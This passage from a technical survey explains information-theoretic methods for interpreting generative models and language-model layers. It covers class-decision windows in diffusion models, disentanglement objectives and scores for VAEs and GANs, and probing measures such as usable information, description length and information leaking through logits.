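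Generation runs from the top of this table to the bottom. At t = 6 both classes are plausible, but their scores hardly differ. By t = 3 the scores differ strongly, but the rival's probability is nearly zero. The transition happens between these times, near t = ½ ln d ≈ 4.6, where λ = 1. The theory gives this time only to within a constant, and in this example the entropy changes fastest at about t = 3.7, where λ is about 6.

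With a process that adds noise without shrinking the data, the same two classes would mix at around t = √d = 100, and the transition would not become relatively sharper as d grows. Handke and colleagues say it is unclear whether this difference matters in practice. Both processes pass through the same SNRs, so the difference comes from the time at which each reaches a given SNR, much as the peak in the Gaussian example depended on the axis.

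### Classes and attributes in trained models

Handke and colleagues estimate the probability of a class step by step during generation, because a trained diffusion model does not give it directly. They start from even odds and, at every step, compare the denoiser's predictions with and without the class label. When the prediction with the label is closer to the next, slightly cleaner image, the odds of the class rise. They repeat this for many generated images and average the results to get the entropy curve.

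Using even odds deliberately distorts the prior. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a prior probability of 0.001, so small that the class would barely affect the average. With even odds, the curves measure how easily one can tell a class from everything else, and the area under them is not the information in the actual label. In simulations with known answers, the even odds caused the largest bias but did not change when the entropy collapsed.

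For EDM2-XS, a small image generator trained on ImageNet, most classes had a single peak in the same middle range of noise, but the model settled "tiger shark" at higher noise and over a longer stretch, and "paintbrush" at much lower noise. Handke and colleagues infer that some classes depend on coarse features and others on fine detail, and the partly denoised pictures they show are consistent with this. The timing also depends on which alternative the model is ruling out. In *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 separated "deer" from "car" earlier than from more similar classes, so there is no single moment at which it settles on "deer".

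Text prompts allow finer comparisons. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Handke and colleagues compared "A wooden chair" with the same prompt plus one attribute. Prompts that added blue walls or a black-and-white style separated from the plain prompt early, at high noise, while those that added a window or a cat separated later. Prompts about a sports car and an orange cat gave a similar order.

The method can mislead when the model does not follow the prompt. In one case the requested cat never appeared, so the curve could not show when the model had drawn it. An added phrase may also change the rest of the scene, and the curve then reflects those changes as well as the attribute. The researchers checked by eye that the model followed their chosen prompts well enough, so their examples are cleaner than a random selection would be. Stable Diffusion XL, a stronger model, gave smoother curves for the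 chair prompts.

### What guidance does to the timing

Guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt or label on each prediction. Handke and colleagues searched for the settings that gave EDM2-XS the best scores on FID and a similar distance based on DINOv2 features, then measured how each setting changed the entropy curves. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, so a lower value means less variety. The noise level, σ, falls from 80 to nearly 0 during generation.

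| Where guidance applies | Strength | FID | DINOv2 distance | Recall | Effect on when the class is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ from 1.50 to 0.27 (best FID) | 2.0 | 3.55 | 126.8 | 0.752 | Little |
| σ from 5.28 to 0.93 (best DINOv2 distance) | 2.5 | 7.20 | 87.8 | 0.723 | Earlier for most classes |
| All noise levels | 1.25 | 7.42 | 101.2 | 0.686 | Much earlier |

The setting with the best FID had little effect on timing because the class was mostly settled before guidance began, so guidance mainly refined details within the class. The other two settings caused the class to be settled earlier, at higher noise, especially for classes such as "tiger shark" whose normal decision window overlaps the guided range. Images varied less when the class was settled earlier, and only one of the two quality scores indicated that they were better.

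These guided curves measure cross-entropy rather than mutual information, because the calculation applies the unguided model's class probabilities to guided pictures. They show how soon the unguided model would assign a guided picture to its class, which is still useful for deciding where to apply guidance.

### Generation as a series of decisions

*The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2025) explains these windows by comparing generation to a game of Twenty Questions in which the answerer has forgotten to choose a word. If the answerer replies at random, with the right probabilities, the questioner still arrives at a word without noticing anything unusual. In diffusion, the score function corresponds to the questioner and the noise to the answers.

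The simplest decision is between two data points, at +1 and −1. The points where the score is zero satisfy

x = tanh(x / σ²).

While σ is above 1, the only solution is x = 0, midway between the two data points, and the score pulls every state towards it. When σ falls below 1, the midpoint becomes unstable and two new solutions move out towards the data. A state near the middle then moves towards one of them, and a small amount of noise determines which. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and the same equation describes a magnet that takes on a direction as it cools.

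Many such splits follow one another in a real dataset. Stančević and Ambrogioni connect them with information through an identity for the uncertainty about the whole clean image X:

dH(X | X_t)/dt = ½ g_t² (E[∇·S(X_t)] + d/σ_t²).

The divergence ∇·S sums how much each component of the score changes when the corresponding value in the noisy image changes. The rate at which a diffusion model gains information is thus an average of derivatives. When this rate is high, neighbouring paths tend to spread apart, and a small change to the state can lead to a different picture. This may be why a small difference in one prediction could grow until the whole composition changed in the word-deletion experiment by Kong and colleagues.

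The identity assumes a perfect score function and, like all the curves so far, describes an average. The class may be settled early in one run while two classes are still plausible in another, and the uncertainty within a single run can rise for a while even as the average falls. Stančević and Ambrogioni therefore also measure the variance between runs. In their Gaussian examples with the shrinking process, this variance peaks around the speciation time, when the class is settled in only some of the runs.

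They add that such temporary rises do not occur in autoregressive models, but the inequality they cite compares averages, so it does not rule out a rise in a single run. Suppose the first token is A 99% of the time and B otherwise. The rest of the text is fixed after A, while 1,000 continuations are equally likely after B. The uncertainty starts at 0.18 bits and rises to about 10 bits if the model draws B.

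### Supplying the label only inside the window

*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests whether the window matters by giving the image generator DiT-XL its class label during only part of the process. The model still produced a recognisable golden retriever when it had the label only between 0.2 and 0.7 on its time scale. Having the label only outside that window gave a much worse result, although textures could still look plausible. In a further test, the model had the label for only a tenth of the process at a time, and a classifier made the fewest errors when that interval began at about 0.4.

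They had located the window by a different method, adding noise to pictures and denoising them again, so the experiment supports the existence of a decisive period but doesn't confirm any particular entropy curve. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) theoretically links this period to one in which the denoiser has to coordinate distant parts of the picture, because a feature that spans the image cannot emerge from each patch separately.

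The window shows when to intervene to change a picture's class, but not which layers or attention modules determine the class, because the curves and the experiment treat the denoiser as a single unit. Finding those components requires attribution or interventions inside the network at each denoising step.

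## Reading the latent variables of autoencoders and GANs

VAEs and GANs generate a picture from one short vector, so explaining the picture means examining only a few numbers. These numbers are useful only if each one controls something recognisable, such as the width of a face, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Researchers have therefore added information-theoretic terms to the training objective to encourage a disentangled code, in which each latent variable corresponds to one factor of variation in the data.

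### InfoGAN rewards information

A GAN's generator can use its random vector in any way that produces convincing images, so changing one entry may change many features at once. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the vector into unstructured noise z and a code c with a simple distribution, such as ten equally likely categories. Because the generator G could still ignore the code, they add an information term to the usual objective V, which G minimises and the discriminator D maximises:

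min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c)).

The weight λ sets how much the information counts. Calculating it exactly would require the true probability of each code given an image, which nobody has, so a further network Q learns to predict the code from the image. Its average log-probability can't exceed that of the true distribution, because the difference between them is a KL divergence. Therefore

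I(c; G(z, c)) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c | x)],

and training raises the right-hand side by adjusting both G and Q. Unlike the estimates from denoisers, this is a real lower bound, since a poor Q can only make it too low. Q resembles the probes that researchers train on the hidden layers of language models, except that here the generator also changes to make the code easier to recover.

On MNIST, the bound for a ten-category code quickly reached 2.30 nats, the code's full entropy, so Q could recover the category from almost any generated image. The researchers found little information about the code in an ordinary GAN with the same kind of network attached.

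InfoGAN examined what its latent code meant by changing one part at a time and keeping everything else fixed, a procedure known as latent traversal. On MNIST, changing the category usually changed the digit, while two continuous codes controlled slant and width. With each category matched to a digit, the categorical code classified the digits with a 5% error rate, although training used no labels.

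High information doesn't guarantee such a result. A generator that marked the category with a faint pattern in one corner of the picture would also reach 2.30 nats. The bound shows only that the code has some recoverable effect on the image, so the traversal is needed to see what that effect is.

### β-VAE puts a price on information

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the second term of the usual VAE objective by a number β greater than 1:

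E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

A latent variable adds nothing to the KL penalty if the encoder gives it the same standard Gaussian distribution for every image, but it then carries no information about the image. With β = 4, an additional nat of KL divergence lowers the loss only if it raises the log-probability of the reconstruction by more than 4 nats.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split this cost, averaged over the training images, into three parts:

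E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The first part, the index-code information I(z; n), measures how well the code z identifies individual training images, where n is an image's index. The second part, the total correlation, measures how strongly the latent variables depend on one another under q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. For two latent variables, the total correlation is their mutual information, which is 1.2 bits if they are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. The last part measures how far the distribution of each latent variable on its own departs from the Gaussian prior.

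A β-VAE raises the price of all three, so at high β the code loses information that the decoder needs. The team's alternative, β-TCVAE, raises the price of total correlation alone:

E[log p(x | z)] − I(z; n) − β KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) − Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Calculating q(z) exactly would require every training image at every step, so β-TCVAE uses a biased estimate from small batches. As β increased, β-TCVAE produced more disentangled codes than β-VAE and remained a better model of the data.

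The codes in InfoGAN and β-VAE have different jobs, which is why InfoGAN rewards information in the code and β-VAE penalises it. InfoGAN's code is a small addition to a noise vector that can supply the remaining detail, whereas a VAE's code has to carry everything needed to reconstruct the image. When Chen, Li and their co-authors removed the penalty on index-code information, the results didn't change significantly, which suggests that the amount of information was not the decisive factor in their tests.

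### Scoring a code with the mutual information gap

Traversals are open to wishful interpretation, so the same team proposed a score for datasets in which the true factors are known. For each factor vₖ, it takes the latent variable with the most information about that factor, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the average over all K factors:

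MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

For example, a dataset might contain pictures of a square or a circle in one of the four cells of a 2 by 2 grid, with all eight combinations equally likely. The latent variable z₁ indicates the shape but is wrong 10% of the time, like the noisy line in the first section. The variable z₂ indicates the column and z₃ the row, both without error.

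| Factor | Entropy | Bits from z₁ | Bits from z₂ | Bits from z₃ | Gap divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Position | 2 bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The MIG is 0.27, and position contributes nothing to it because two latent variables tie. But row and column are a sensible way to describe position, and the same code would have scored 0.84 if the evaluator had listed them as separate factors.

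The score can also be too high. Suppose z₁ took eight values, one for each combination of shape and position, while z₂ and z₃ carried no information. Both normalized gaps would then be 1, and so would the MIG, although z₁ mixes the two factors. A high MIG means that one latent variable is much more informative about each factor than the others are, but two factors can share the same variable.

The MIG also concerns only the encoder, since it measures how much information a latent variable carries about a factor in existing images. A traversal changes the decoder's input, so someone who wants to control generation needs the traversal as well.

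### Why the data alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding a disentangled code from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the model and the data. A Gaussian code shows why. Let z₁ control the size of a shape and z₂ its brightness, and let both be independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

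u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new variables each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is zero, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first rotates u back to z generates the same pictures with the same probabilities. But changing u₁ now changes size and brightness together. Each new variable carries half a bit of information about size, so the gap for size is zero.

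Measures of information don't resolve the ambiguity, because the total correlation is zero for both codes and each code as a whole has the same information about the picture. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density, because one can convert each variable to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. This gives infinitely many mixtures in which every new variable depends on every old one.

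Despite the theorem, existing methods may still work in practice if their designs happen to favour the right code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE-based methods, seven datasets, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. They evaluated the models with six disentanglement scores.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Measures that don't need labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good runs.

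They also tested whether settings chosen on one labelled dataset work on another. When the dataset and the score stayed the same, a model with the chosen settings matched or beat a randomly selected one in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the score changed too. A published traversal therefore shows that a method can produce a good model, but someone who trains the same method may not get one.

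A VAE's encoder returns a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and users usually read the mean. The study also found that stronger regularisation generally made the sampled latent variables less dependent on one another, as intended, but made their means more dependent. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores don't always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

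### Ways to remove the ambiguity

One remedy is weak supervision, which provides hints about the factors without labelling them. Suppose we have pairs of pictures that differ only in size. In the original code, only z₁ changes within each pair, but in the rotated code both u₁ and u₂ change. Requiring that only one variable change rules out the rotation. Locatello and colleagues recommend using grouped data of this kind, or the order of frames in a video. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are now strong identifiability guarantees for models with additional observed variables or temporal structure. These are proofs that the true factors are the only solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

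A second remedy restricts the decoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define factors by their derivatives. If g is the decoder, a small change in one latent variable must move the picture at right angles to a small change in any other:

(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

For a bright shape on a black background, brightness changes the pixels inside the shape and size changes those at its edge, so the condition holds. After the 45-degree rotation, the product of the two new directions is half the difference between the squared lengths of the old ones. It is zero only if size and brightness change the picture by equal amounts. In that case the rotated code also satisfies the condition, which helps explain why their proof for independent factors allows at most one to be Gaussian. They also prove a version for dependent factors,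 provided every combination of factor values is possible.

Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the impossibility result, but it seems closer to an example of what Locatello and colleagues asked for, since the right angles are an added assumption. The assumption won't suit every factor. Two lamps on the same side of a face brighten many of the same pixels, but most people would count them as separate factors. Like the theorem, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) replaces statistical assumptions with conditions on how the factors act.

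The same idea may explain why VAEs disentangle at all. A standard VAE encoder represents the uncertainty in each latent variable separately. If it estimates size with a standard deviation of 0.1 and brightness with one of 0.5, the errors in the rotated variables have a covariance of 0.12, which such an encoder can't represent. This favours the unrotated code. Simon and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a β-VAE an encoder that can represent correlated errors. The table shows the average MIG over ten runs. FactorVAE, like β-TCVAE, penalises total correlation, but estimates it with an additional discriminator.

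| Model | dSprites | 3DShapes |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.107 | 0.228 |
| FactorVAE | 0.164 | 0.298 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.178 | 0.290 |
| β-VAE with flexible encoder | 0.044 | 0.062 |

The flexible encoder made disentanglement clearly worse, even though the pressure towards independent latent variables remained. This is good evidence that low total correlation isn't enough for disentanglement. But the scores of the standard models also varied greatly between runs, and even the best average was below 0.3 on simple artificial images.

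In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether repeated training gives the same code from whether that code matches the true factors. They prove that a plain autoencoder's code is nearly the same each time, up to a rotation, if its decoder doesn't distort distances much. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, can then find the rotation. The result matches the true factors only if they are independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that produces the images also roughly preserves distances.

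Modularity measures the degree to which each latent variable encodes only one factor. Over four datasets, ICA raised the autoencoder's average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. However, ICA's codes were less compact, with more latent variables encoding the same factor. On pictures of a real robot, β-TCVAE had higher modularity than ICA, 0.51 to 0.44. The comparison used labels to select the models, so it shows the best each method can achieve, but not how a user without labels would choose a model.

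Evaluation remains a weak point. Joshi and colleagues tested common scores on artificial codes whose quality they knew. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with its best-matching latent variable. It was perfect for a code that kept only one of ten factors, and 0.83 for random noise when there were half as many latent variables as samples. It also approaches 1 for thoroughly mixed codes if the factors are highly correlated. Simon and colleagues used this score in their experiments with dependent factors, but also reported a second measure that is zero only when the recovery is correct.

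### Using a generative model to explain a classifier

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020), the generative model is a tool, and the thing it explains is a separate image classifier. The method trains a generator g with two groups of latent variables. Changes in the first group, a, should affect the classifier's output Y, while the second group, b, describes everything else in the image. For a classifier that recognises colours, a should come to control colour and b shape. The objective is

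max_g I(a; Y) + λ D(p(g(a, b)), p(X)),

where D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones. In the image experiments, g is the decoder of a VAE and D is the usual lower bound.

Here the mutual information equals the information flow from a to Y, the causal measure introduced earlier, because the latent variables are independent draws with no common cause. The equality depends on this independence, which the VAE objective encourages but doesn't guarantee.

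To choose the number of latent variables, the researchers first add variables to *b* until the generator stops improving as a model of the images. They then move variables from *b* to *a* one at a time, raising λ to keep the images realistic, and stop when I(*a*; Y) levels off. A user interprets the result with a traversal, changing one variable in *a* and watching both the picture and the classifier's output. This can reveal a change of shape or texture that a saliency map would show only as a patch of important pixels. It also avoids implausible inputs, such as a loan application with a negative number of late payments.

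The rotation problem returns if *a* contains several variables, because rotating them leaves I(*a*; Y) unchanged. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept this because they aim to separate what matters to the classifier from what doesn't, not to give each variable its own meaning. The method also combines the two families of explanation, because its objective is measured in bits but training the generator to increase that information requires the classifier's gradient with respect to the image.

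## Measuring what the hidden layers of a language model carry

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of up to thousands of numbers for every token, rather than the short latent vector of a VAE or GAN. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers. The measured amount of information about the prompt barely differs from layer to layer, so researchers usually measure how easily a probe can extract a particular property, such as a word's part of speech, and test separately whether the model uses it.

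### Why raw mutual information barely separates layers

According to the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information. If X is the input and a network computes layer T₂ from layer T₁ alone, then

I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂),

and the same holds for information about any property Y of the input. A reversible step doesn't lose information either, since mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling. Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely prompts. As long as a layer's activations differ between the four, even in the ninth decimal place, that layer carries 2 bits about the prompt. This is as true of the last layer as of the first, and an untrained network with random weights would usually give the same figure.

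The inequality applies to whole layers, so the information measured at a single position can rise with depth without contradicting it. Attention can add information from other positions to the vector at that position. In "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" starts out the same whichever country the prompt names, but a few layers later it may depend strongly on the country.

With continuous inputs, the mutual information between the inputs and a hidden layer is often infinite, for the same reason as in Pan and colleagues' work on the frequency bands of images. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* that it stays finite only if there is noise. Ordinary networks have no noise, so the researchers assume a small amount in the calculation and concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

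### The dispute over compression

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used mutual information to study how networks learn. They started from the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps as little information about the input as possible while retaining what matters for the output. During training, they tracked each layer T's mutual information with the input, I(X; T), and with the output, I(T; Y). The plot of one against the other became known as the information plane. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) describes two phases, in which the network first reduces its errors quickly and then slowly compresses its representations by discarding information about the input.

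A deterministic layer that keeps its inputs distinct cannot discard information, so lost information cannot explain the measured compression. The first experiments used very small networks and estimated information by sorting activations into bins. Suppose a layer has a single unit, t = tanh(wx), where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and x is −1, −0.2, 0.2 or 1 with equal probability. With w = 1, the activations are about −0.76, −0.20, 0.20 and 0.76. Four bins of width 0.5 separate them, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training raises w to 5, the activations become about −1.00, −0.76, 0.76 and 1.00. These fill only the two outer bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit.

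But x and t still determine each other, so the true information is 2 bits throughout. With bins of width 0.1, the estimate would also have stayed at 2 bits. For a deterministic layer, the binned estimate equals the entropy of the binned activations, so it measures how closely the activations cluster. Clustering may well help a network classify, but it describes the distances between activations and doesn't show that the layer has lost information.

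The drop in this example also depends on tanh, which levels off at both ends. If the unit computed t = wx instead, the four activations would stay in separate bins. Saxe and colleagues found a similar dependence in trained networks. Gabrié and colleagues report that the original results could be reproduced on small networks, but that the pattern changed greatly with the type of nonlinearity. They also used a formula from statistical physics to study larger networks trained on artificial data, and concluded that the relationship between compression and generalization "remains elusive". The compression phase is therefore not a safe basis for explaining a language model, and any curve of I(X; T) needs to be published with its bin width or assumed noise.

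### Counting only the bits a probe can extract

Intercepted messages in a strong cipher carry full information about an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, yet they are useless to a reader without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that a measure of information should take account of who is reading. They restrict the reader to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

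H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors receive no input. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors and Gaussian errors with fixed variance, I_V is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

Usable information can grow as a network computes, so it doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose a layer holds two fair bits, x₁ and x₂, as separate numbers, and a probe has to predict their XOR. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than guessing, so the layer has 0 usable bits. If the next layer adds a third number, x₁x₂, a linear probe can compute the XOR as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information with the XOR is 1 bit in both layers.

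To measure usable information at a layer, researchers record the activations for labelled examples and train a probe on some of them. On the remaining examples, they average −log₂ of the probability the probe gives the correct label. They then subtract this average from the same average for a predictor that uses only the label frequencies. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from a finite sample are reliable if the family of predictors is not too complex, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that when the probes are neural networks, training may not find the best one. The estimate then tends to be too low, so a high value is stronger evidence that the information is present than a low value is that it's absent.

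Like pointwise information, the difference can be negative for a single example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as a case where the predictor would do better to ignore the input. The paper adds that an average over a subgroup isn't strictly usable information, because the predictor learned from a different distribution.

### Control tasks and description length

A flexible probe may learn to compute a property itself, so high accuracy is only weak evidence that the layer encodes it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every context. Because the tags were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control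 task, and recommended tuning the probe to maximise it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy instead. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a layer's activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With their online code, the two first agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block at full cost, which is log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

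L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on the first i blocks.

Suppose a researcher probes two layers for a yes-or-no property using 800 labelled words. The probe reaches 90% accuracy on both layers, but it takes 100 examples on layer A and 400 on layer B. If the probe's confidence always matches its accuracy, encoding a label takes an average of 0.47 bits at 90% accuracy, 0.81 bits at 75% and 0.97 bits at 60%.

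| Block | Accuracy on layer A | Cost | Accuracy on layer B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | no probe yet | 100 bits | no probe yet | 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 90% | 47 bits | 60% | 97 bits |
| Next 200 | 90% | 94 bits | 75% | 162 bits |
| Last 400 | 90% | 188 bits | 90% | 188 bits |
| Total | | 428 bits | | 547 bits |

If the receiver already had the final probe, sending the labels would take about 375 bits for either layer. Learning the probe from examples adds 53 bits for layer A and 172 bits for layer B. The property is much easier to extract from layer A, but final accuracy doesn't show this difference.

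Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, an early language model whose layer 0 represents each word without its context. They trained the probe on about 950,000 words labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting already known to have low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
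|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. Yet encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy on real tags, but encoding the tags from layer 2 took about 20% more bits. Voita and Titov also found that code length, unlike accuracy, was stable across ten probe settings. Code length grows with the size of the dataset, so code lengths are comparable only when the examples are the same.

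A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The weights have a probability distribution, and the code length is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels plus the KL divergence between that distribution and a fixed prior. These two terms trade off as they do in a VAE. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that variational codes are often longer than necessary and that online codes come much closer to the shortest possible length. On ELMo, though, the variational code was slightly shorter in all six comparisons, and both codes ranked the layers in the same order. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on subsets of increasing size.

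### What a layer adds to the words themselves

A probe on layer 0 of ELMo was already 93.7% accurate, so much of what a probe extracts from a later layer may simply be the identity of the word. Conditional probing removes that part. If B is a baseline, such as the word's vector at layer 0, and T is the layer under study, the conditional usable information is

I_V(T → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, T).

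A researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together, then subtracts the second probe's average surprise on new examples from the first's. For part of speech, the difference mainly reflects what the context contributes, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

As with ordinary conditional information, a low value can mean that the layer repeats what is in the baseline, not that it lacks the property. The choice of probe still matters. If the baseline B holds x₁, the layer T holds x₂ and the property is their XOR, the conditional mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe extracts none of it.

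### What survives in a one-word answer

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied how much irrelevant information remains when a model produces its output. They showed images to three models that accept pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes, most of them linear, to recover other facts about the image from the hidden states and from the logits, the scores the model gives every token in its vocabulary before they become probabilities.

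The experiments used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, along with noisy or blurred copies, and were then repeated on photographs from COCO. All questions about an image stayed in the same data split, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising images. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first column is the average error in counting the objects that the question did not mention. The second is a probe's accuracy at detecting a person in a photograph when the question was about something else.

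| What the probe receives | Counting error, artificial scenes | Person present, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 2.00 | 50% |
| Best hidden layer | 0.60 | 94% |
| Top 2 logits | 1.78 | 50% |
| Top logits, twice the number of layers | 1.27 | 73% |
| Top logits, 15 or 13 times the number of layers | 0.84 | 92% |
| The same, but with only 20 visible per answer | 1.55 | 58% |

The models have between 33 and 41 layers by the researchers' count, so the fourth row uses roughly 70 to 80 logits and the fifth uses several hundred. The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", contain little information about the rest of the scene. Several hundred logits contain nearly as much information about whether a person is present as the best hidden layer does.

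Surprisingly few logits are enough to retain this information. We would expect the complete set to retain it, because the model computes the logits from its last hidden vector with a linear map. This map is usually reversible, since the vocabulary normally has many more tokens than the vector has entries.

A probe on Qwen's hidden states perfectly identified the shape of the object in the question, but the question always named the shape, so the probe may have read it from the words rather than the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes predicted the mentioned attributes more accurately, but they could also recover the unmentioned ones well from half as many logits as there are layers.

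They also compared the logits with the tuned lens, which uses a trained linear map at each layer to estimate what the model would output if it stopped there. The tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" across all the layers give as many numbers as the fourth row of the table, and the two sets contained similar amounts of information. This matters for privacy because users can often see some of the final logits, but seldom the hidden layers.

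The last row simulates the many commercial interfaces that return only the top 20. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that probes can still reliably recover many attributes, but this seems too strong for the photographs, where a probe detected an unmentioned person only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. On two tasks with the artificial scenes, probes did better than chance after as few as 100 queries, and their performance began to level off at around 5,000.

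### Descriptions in words, and signals before an answer

A probe can only test for a property that someone has chosen and labelled. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this restriction by turning an activation into a written description and then rebuilding the activation from that description (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., *Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026). A better reconstruction means the description has preserved more of the activation's information.

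The length of the description limits how much information it can hold. Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 50 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 830 bits. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. The two halves could learn to use small choices of wording as a private code, just as InfoGAN's generator could mark a category with a faint pattern in a corner. If the score is a squared distance, it may also reward describing large but unimportant parts of the activation.

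Barez and colleagues discuss a related problem with LatentQA, a method that trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer a plausible answer from the prompt. Its answer would then explain the prompt rather than what the activation represents. They report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common.

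Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, trained a linear probe on a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The study covered three models and three sets of reasoning questions, with 200 questions for each combination. It scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

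Asking the three models to reason step by step raised their average accuracy from 34.2% to 47.3%, but lowered each model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. On that test, the probe could still predict well which questions Qwen would answer correctly. Vera suggests that the model may hold useful information that it doesn't use to choose the correct answer. But the probe might only be detecting how hard each question is, which it could do even if the hidden state didn't contain the answer. Each probe had tens of thousands of input values but only about 120 training questions, and several performed much worse on new questions than on their training questions. Probes trained on one style of prompt were often less accurate on another, so a probe may need retraining when the prompt changes.

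### Decodable does not mean used

All these methods measure what information someone can extract from a model, but the later layers may never use it. Fedzechkina and colleagues found, for example, that the extra attributes in the logits didn't change the probability of answering "yes" or "no". A hidden vector may contain information left over from earlier processing, or a property may be decodable only because it correlates with another one that the model does use.

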